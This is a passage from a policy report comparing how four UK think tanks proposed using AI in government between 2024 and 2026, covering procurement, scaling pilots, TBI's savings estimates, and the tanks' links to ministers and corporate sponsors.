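The only confirmed government citation of Reform from these years is Darren Jones's remark about old IT systems in his July 2026 speech. It is unconfirmed whether the Action Plan, the *State of digital government review* or the Public Accounts Committee's report of March 2025 cites Reform, or whether any minister credited its AI proposals in a Commons debate. Reform gave no oral evidence at the committee's hearing for that report, as all three witnesses were officials.

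### The Scaling State

Re:State returned to the subject on 5 October 2026 with *The Scaling State*, which contains 20 ideas for changing how government pays for, buys and tests technology. The paper's sponsor, Accenture, stands to gain if departments adopt more AI.

The first problem is how to buy the most advanced AI models. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) noted that the government had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to work together on AI in the public sector. None of these agreements lets departments buy the companies' products. The three companies are also missing from the four main frameworks, or lists of approved suppliers, through which government buys almost all its technology. Developers can reach some models through existing cloud contracts, but commercial teams are often unsure whether this counts as a new purchase. In the United States,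 by contrast, the federal purchasing agency agreed deals that offered ChatGPT and Claude to every agency for $1 a year. Re:State wants a new purchasing route for these models.

Re:State also wants what Hill calls "middle-out" teams, which are centrally funded technical specialists working inside departments. They would choose where AI could help most, test it there and get more central funding as they showed results. Hill said that the No10 Innovation Fellowship already does this on a small scale, so Re:State is asking ministers to expand something they had already started.

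The idea also departs from Reform's position in 2024, when the think tank blamed pilotitis on weak leadership from the centre and proposed a central service to fix it. Hill now says that pilotitis tends to result when a central team picks the uses of AI and builds the tools.

Two other proposals are meant to keep ministers interested. Each year the government would publish a Technology Statement, modelled on the Budget, setting out its plans, results and remaining problems. A new independent Office for Technology Assessment would presumably do for technology what the Office for Budget Responsibility does for the public finances. Re:State was not alone in seeing a need for more accountability, as MPs had complained in June that the government's digital plans lacked overall measures of success.

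Some of the evidence in *The Scaling State* went out of date within weeks. Hill cited a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants, in which 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. Three weeks later, Re:State's *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (2026) found that 82% of 1,747 respondents used AI. Part of the increase may reflect who chose to answer. But if most officials now use AI, getting them to try it is no longer the main difficulty, and Re:State's case depends on its other claim, that departments gain little when individuals only work faster.

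Hill supported that claim with three evaluations of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In a GDS trial with 20,000 officials in late 2024, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, and the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence of higher productivity. Hill concluded that results depend on how a department introduces the software. They may also depend on what the department measures, because the first two results are for time saved and the third is for productivity. Staff can save time without their department producing more, so the three results fit Hill's warning about individual gains better than his conclusion about how the software is introduced.

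Web and news searches found no government reply to *The Scaling State*. Its complaints suggest that the 2024 proposals had little practical effect. Re:State says that promising AI projects still "too often remain isolated" and struggle to grow, as Reform said two years earlier. Re:State would also hardly need to propose in 2026 that teams receive more money as they show results if government had taken up automatic funding for successful pilots in 2024. However, the probation tools show that some projects did spread, and a think tank publishing new remedies has some reason to describe the problem as unsolved.

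## How Reform compares with three other think tanks

Reform was one of several think tanks advising ministers on AI. Three others published plans between 2024 and 2026. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), which the former Labour prime minister runs, advises governments around the world. The Institute for Government is a charity that studies how Whitehall works, and Policy Exchange is a centre-right think tank. Between them, the three published several of Reform's main ideas before Reform did.

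Their influence is harder to compare because, for the three rivals, the research for this report did not cover ministers' transparency returns, the footnotes of committee reports, donor lists or replies to criticism of their funding or access. Reform's list of citations and contacts is longer partly because the search on Reform was longer, so it does not show that ministers listened to Reform more.

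### The Tony Blair Institute's plan

TBI published its main plan, *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), on 20 May 2024, about six weeks before the general election. It wrote the paper with Faculty, a company that builds AI systems, whose chief executive, Marc Warner, signed the foreword with Blair. The paper proposed an AI Mission Control in Downing Street, which would combine CDDO and i.AI under a chief executive who reported to the Prime Minister. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury would take charge of digital government, and the Treasury would tell departments to include AI in their funding bids.

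A few departments would become "AI exemplars" and copy the working methods of successful technology companies, including their office design. Every department would also have to give others a secure, documented way to access its data. By 2030, each citizen would have a digital assistant that checked in the background which services they could claim.

TBI widened the plan in January 2026. *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, 2026) proposed a universal digital ID, shared national platforms for services such as health and education, and live data that would show problems early. Ministers would set thresholds and watch the data instead of relying on inspections after the event. Funding would go to tools that worked rather than to institutions. In September TBI also called for much more independent testing of AI, according to *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI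 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026). Blair argued that governments should not slow their use of AI in response to growing public worry about it.

### How TBI reached £40 billion

The 2024 paper's headline figure is a gain of £40 billion a year. It is based on an internal CDDO finding, reported by the National Audit Office, that AI could take over about a third of tasks. Macon-Cooney and colleagues valued this at £58 billion a year. They assumed that the gains would build up between 2025 and 2029, adjusted for inflation, and arrived at £199.7 billion over the five years, an average of about £40 billion a year.

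They set this against costs of £9.2 billion over the same period. About half, £4.7 billion, would pay for computing. Most of the rest would go on linking departments' data and building thousands of small AI tools, with £607 million for specialist staff.

The paper's own working shows several weaknesses. The most serious is that it gives three different accounts of what AI could do with a third of tasks. In the summary, AI could improve them. In a later chapter, it could replace a third of routine tasks, and in the costing, it could automate a third of tasks in general. The difference matters because a tool that improves a task may save only a few minutes.

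The foreword also treats the £40 billion as money saved, but the analysis measures productivity. A department that saves staff time saves money only if it then employs fewer people. Otherwise the gain is extra work, which may be worth having but does not reduce the budget. The costs in the paper exclude redundancy pay.

The timing was optimistic too. Five full years at £58 billion is £290 billion, so the £199.7 billion total depends on government achieving about two-thirds of the full benefit on average, or somewhat less after inflation, in a period starting only months after publication. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also make a small error in presenting £40 billion a year as the gain after costs. Subtracting £9.2 billion in costs from the total leaves £190.5 billion over five years, or about £38 billion a year.

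Other estimates were lower. The paper cites an estimate of £24 billion a year for generative AI in public-sector jobs, from the Institute for Public Policy Research, another think tank. Reform's range is £4.8 billion to £40 billion, and the upper figure is the same as TBI's, so Reform may have borrowed it.

Some of the smaller savings depend on evidence from Faculty, which had a commercial interest in showing that AI works. For example, the authors claimed that government could save £65 million a year on public consultations. They based this on Faculty's report of a near-sevenfold efficiency gain at Verian, a research company, which they applied to about 750 government consultations.

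Another example concerns Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Macon-Cooney and colleagues calculated that better sorting of cases could clear the backlog of new claims in ten months for less than £100,000. That sum covers running every application through an AI model at about 10p each, but not building the system or connecting it to the benefit office's computers. The paper put the total backlog at 780,000 people, including those who were not new claimants. By January 2026 Large and Wain put the number waiting for a decision at 826,609, so the department either did not try the idea or did not get the predicted result.

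### The Institute for Government on pilots and policy making

The Institute for Government was more cautious about such numbers. After two private roundtables, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill wrote in *Whitehall and AI* that estimates of how far AI will change government work are "fraught with assumptions". They welcomed the variety of pilots in Whitehall and expected some to fail. But they found no consistent way to decide which pilots to expand and which to stop, and nobody clearly responsible for deciding. They thought DSIT could take on this role, provided that it worked with departments that were already innovating and did not try to control them.

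Aiyar-Majeed and Gill also worried that once an AI tool is in wide use, busy staff have a strong incentive to trust it more and more, even though officials usually promise that a human will check its work. Reform's interviewee had made a similar point about the Post Office's Horizon system. Reform used that point to argue that government was too cautious about AI, while Aiyar-Majeed and Gill used theirs to argue for ensuring that staff actually check the tool's work.

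The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from early 2025, examines how AI could make it harder for officials to learn a subject, a problem that Reform's reports largely pass over. Junior officials have traditionally learned by gathering and summarising evidence, which AI can do in seconds. Senior officials will still need subject knowledge to spot a plausible but wrong answer. The paper suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff at first, while testing other ways to train them, such as apprenticeships or time in frontline services. It also recommends recruiting more people from outside government.

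The Institute for Government was working on technology well before the current wave of AI. In October 2020 it urged government to try AI and better data in more areas of policy. It also reported that the post of government chief data officer, which Ben Gummer had announced at Reform's conference in 2017, had been vacant since that year.

### Policy Exchange and "superintelligence"

Policy Exchange published its main paper on AI in government, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, on 9 June 2025. In it, de Minckwitz (2025) argued that existing institutions cannot keep up with the technology and that small improvements are no longer enough. "Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than people.

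City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* sets out the proposals. An Office for Superintelligence would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared they were, much as the Office for Budget Responsibility checks the public finances. Each department would have an AI minister, who would sit on a council that wrote five-year and ten-year plans. Training would be compulsory for senior officials. A year earlier, TBI had described naming an AI minister in each department as current practice, so that idea was not new.

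The most radical proposal came in de Minckwitz's newspaper article *Can AI do it better?*, which imagined a civil service of 250,000 people in 2030, down from 514,000 in December 2024, with AI agents handling all but the most sensitive casework. His evidence falls far short of supporting a cut of that size. He cited a study in which today's tools could save more than 8 million hours a year at the benefits and tax departments, roughly the work of 5,000 full-time staff. He expected far larger savings once departments connected their systems, but gave no calculation for them.

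### Where the four agree and differ

| | Reform / Re:State | TBI | Institute for Government | Policy Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who should lead** | A central AI service under a Chief AI Officer; by 2026, funded teams inside departments | A Downing Street unit whose head reports to the Prime Minister | DSIT, working with departments | A council of AI ministers |
| **Funding** | A £1 billion fund, with more money for pilots that succeed | AI in every department's bid, with money pooled across projects | A common test of which pilots to expand | Investment in systems before extra staff |
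| **Jobs** | Better pay for specialists, training for managers | AI takes over routine work; specialists earn at least 75% of the market rate | Planning with unions; protection for junior officials' learning | About half as many civil servants by 2030, with retraining |
| **Risk** | Less fear of failure | Auditors accept some failed projects; humans stay accountable | Tolerance of failed pilots, with real human checks | Faster change, with an independent body auditing readiness |
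| **Suppliers** | Existing commercial tools and simpler buying rules | Mostly commercial models, but a state-owned one for national security | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The think tanks disagree most sharply over jobs. Policy Exchange saw a much smaller civil service as a goal, whereas Aiyar-Majeed and Gill warned of job losses and of more intense work for those who stay. In an older report, the Institute for Government asked every government organisation to plan for how automation would affect its staff. TBI mostly wrote about freeing people for better work, though its £40 billion would be hard to turn into cash savings without cutting posts.

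Reform and TBI both wanted i.AI inside a stronger central body with a single head, and TBI proposed this more than three months before Reform. TBI had also recommended a senior AI lead in every public body, possibly with the title of chief AI officer. HMRC's appointment of a Chief AI Officer is therefore closer to TBI's proposal than to Reform's, which was to have one officer for the whole government. The post of prime ministerial adviser on AI, which Andy Burnham's government created in 2026, also resembles TBI's Mission Control chief more than Reform's head of a service.

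Even Reform's most unusual proposal, automatic funding for successful pilots, had a precedent. In May 2024 TBI suggested a competition for local councils that would guarantee "gradual increases in funding" to successful projects. Reform's version rested on the same principle but was more detailed and was designed for central departments.

Re:State's newer ideas also overlap with its rivals'. It proposed an independent Office for Technology Assessment 16 months after Policy Exchange proposed a similar watchdog. In 2024, TBI called for specialist teams inside every department. Re:State later proposed similar teams, but they would receive central funding as they showed results.

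Of the four think tanks, only Reform seems to have proposed the £1 billion figure, the restriction of that money to six proven uses of AI, the course for middle managers and the annual Technology Statement. Government has adopted none of these as proposed.

### Links with ministers and money

TBI has the best documented link with the people who wrote government policy on AI. Matt Clifford reviewed its 2024 paper before publication, according to the acknowledgements. Two months later ministers asked him to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Another reviewer, Sir Patrick Vallance, became science minister in July 2024. Both men therefore knew TBI's proposals in detail, but they did not necessarily endorse them, and both already had their own views on AI.

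The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) also had public access to the minister in charge. *The Reimagined State*, a web page about TBI's programme, advertises a recorded conversation between Blair and Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, at London Tech Week in 2025. Like Darren Jones's speech to Re:State, the conversation confirms friendly relations but not a private meeting.

TBI did not get its main request despite these contacts. In July 2024 ministers moved the government's digital teams to DSIT rather than to Downing Street, and the Treasury's chief secretary did not take charge of them.

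Policy Exchange's clearest links to government were through people who had already worked there. De Minckwitz had advised David Cameron and Theresa May and was chief of staff to Oliver Dowden when Dowden was Deputy Prime Minister. Dowden and Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, both endorsed de Minckwitz's report. A third endorsement, from the Labour MP Kanishka Narayan, may matter more because by February 2026 he was Minister for Artificial Intelligence and Online Safety, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). He is the only person known to have backed one of these think tanks' AI reports and then become AI minister. It is unconfirmed whether he pursued any of the report's proposals in office.

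No staff member is confirmed to have moved from the Institute for Government to an AI post in government. Its ideas may reach government in other ways. It held private roundtables on AI, and officials who run AI projects would be the obvious people to invite. It also gave evidence to MPs alongside Re:State in September 2026.

It is unconfirmed whether the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) or the UK government's response, published the same day, names any of the four think tanks. There is better evidence that Clifford influenced Policy Exchange than that Policy Exchange influenced him, because Policy Exchange's report said it built on his recommendations.

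Every think tank whose partners are known worked with companies that could profit from its advice. Accenture and Newton sponsored Reform's papers, and the software consultancy Scott Logic partnered with the Institute for Government on its roundtables. Faculty went further and helped write TBI's paper, which recommends that government work closely with AI companies.

TBI also has a link to Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison has given TBI large sums through his foundation. TBI's 2024 paper lists Oracle first among the cloud companies from which public bodies should seek favourable rates. But the authors also wanted departments to choose their own providers and cloud companies to compete more, which would not obviously help Oracle. It is unconfirmed who paid for Policy Exchange's report.

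### Who first asked for pilots to spread?

The advice to move from AI pilots to wide use is a good test of whether anyone can claim credit for a policy, because all four bodies gave some version of it, and Clifford put it in the government's Action Plan before the last of them had published. These are the earliest statements found, and any of the think tanks may have said the same thing before:

- **15 March 2024:** The National Audit Office reports that many public bodies are piloting AI but few use it widely.
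- **20 May 2024:** TBI warns that "tentative pilots and ad hoc experiments" will not be enough.
- **July 2024:** Ministers ask Clifford to write the Action Plan.
- **Late August 2024 or after:** The Institute for Government asks who will decide which pilots to expand. Its article has no date, but it cites a web page that the authors consulted on 29 August.
- **4 September 2024:** Reform publishes its report on pilotitis.
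- **13 January 2025:** Clifford's plan tells public bodies to "scan, pilot, scale".
- **9 June 2025:** Policy Exchange argues that incremental change is no longer enough, which is a broader complaint than the others'.

Policy Exchange published too late to be a source for Clifford's advice. TBI, the Institute for Government and Reform all published in time for him to read their work. TBI is the most likely source of the three because he reviewed its paper. But he could have learned the same thing from the auditors, who published before any of the three, or from officials who had watched their own pilots stall.

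The think tanks also used the same evidence and read each other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence of which one persuaded a minister. TBI and the Institute for Government both cited the auditors' report, and TBI and Reform both used the same official figure for failed digital recruitment campaigns. The Institute for Government's paper on policy making quotes a TBI adviser, Tom Westgarth, and acknowledges his comments on a draft.

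Clifford's "scan, pilot, scale" is too general to attribute to any particular source. A recommendation to fund successful pilots automatically would have suggested the influence of Reform or TBI.

TBI asked for "AI exemplar" departments in 2024, and the government later used the same distinctive word when it named its test projects the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. The government applied it to individual projects rather than departments. GDS had also called 25 services "exemplars" when it rebuilt them a decade earlier, so officials did not need a think tank to suggest the word.
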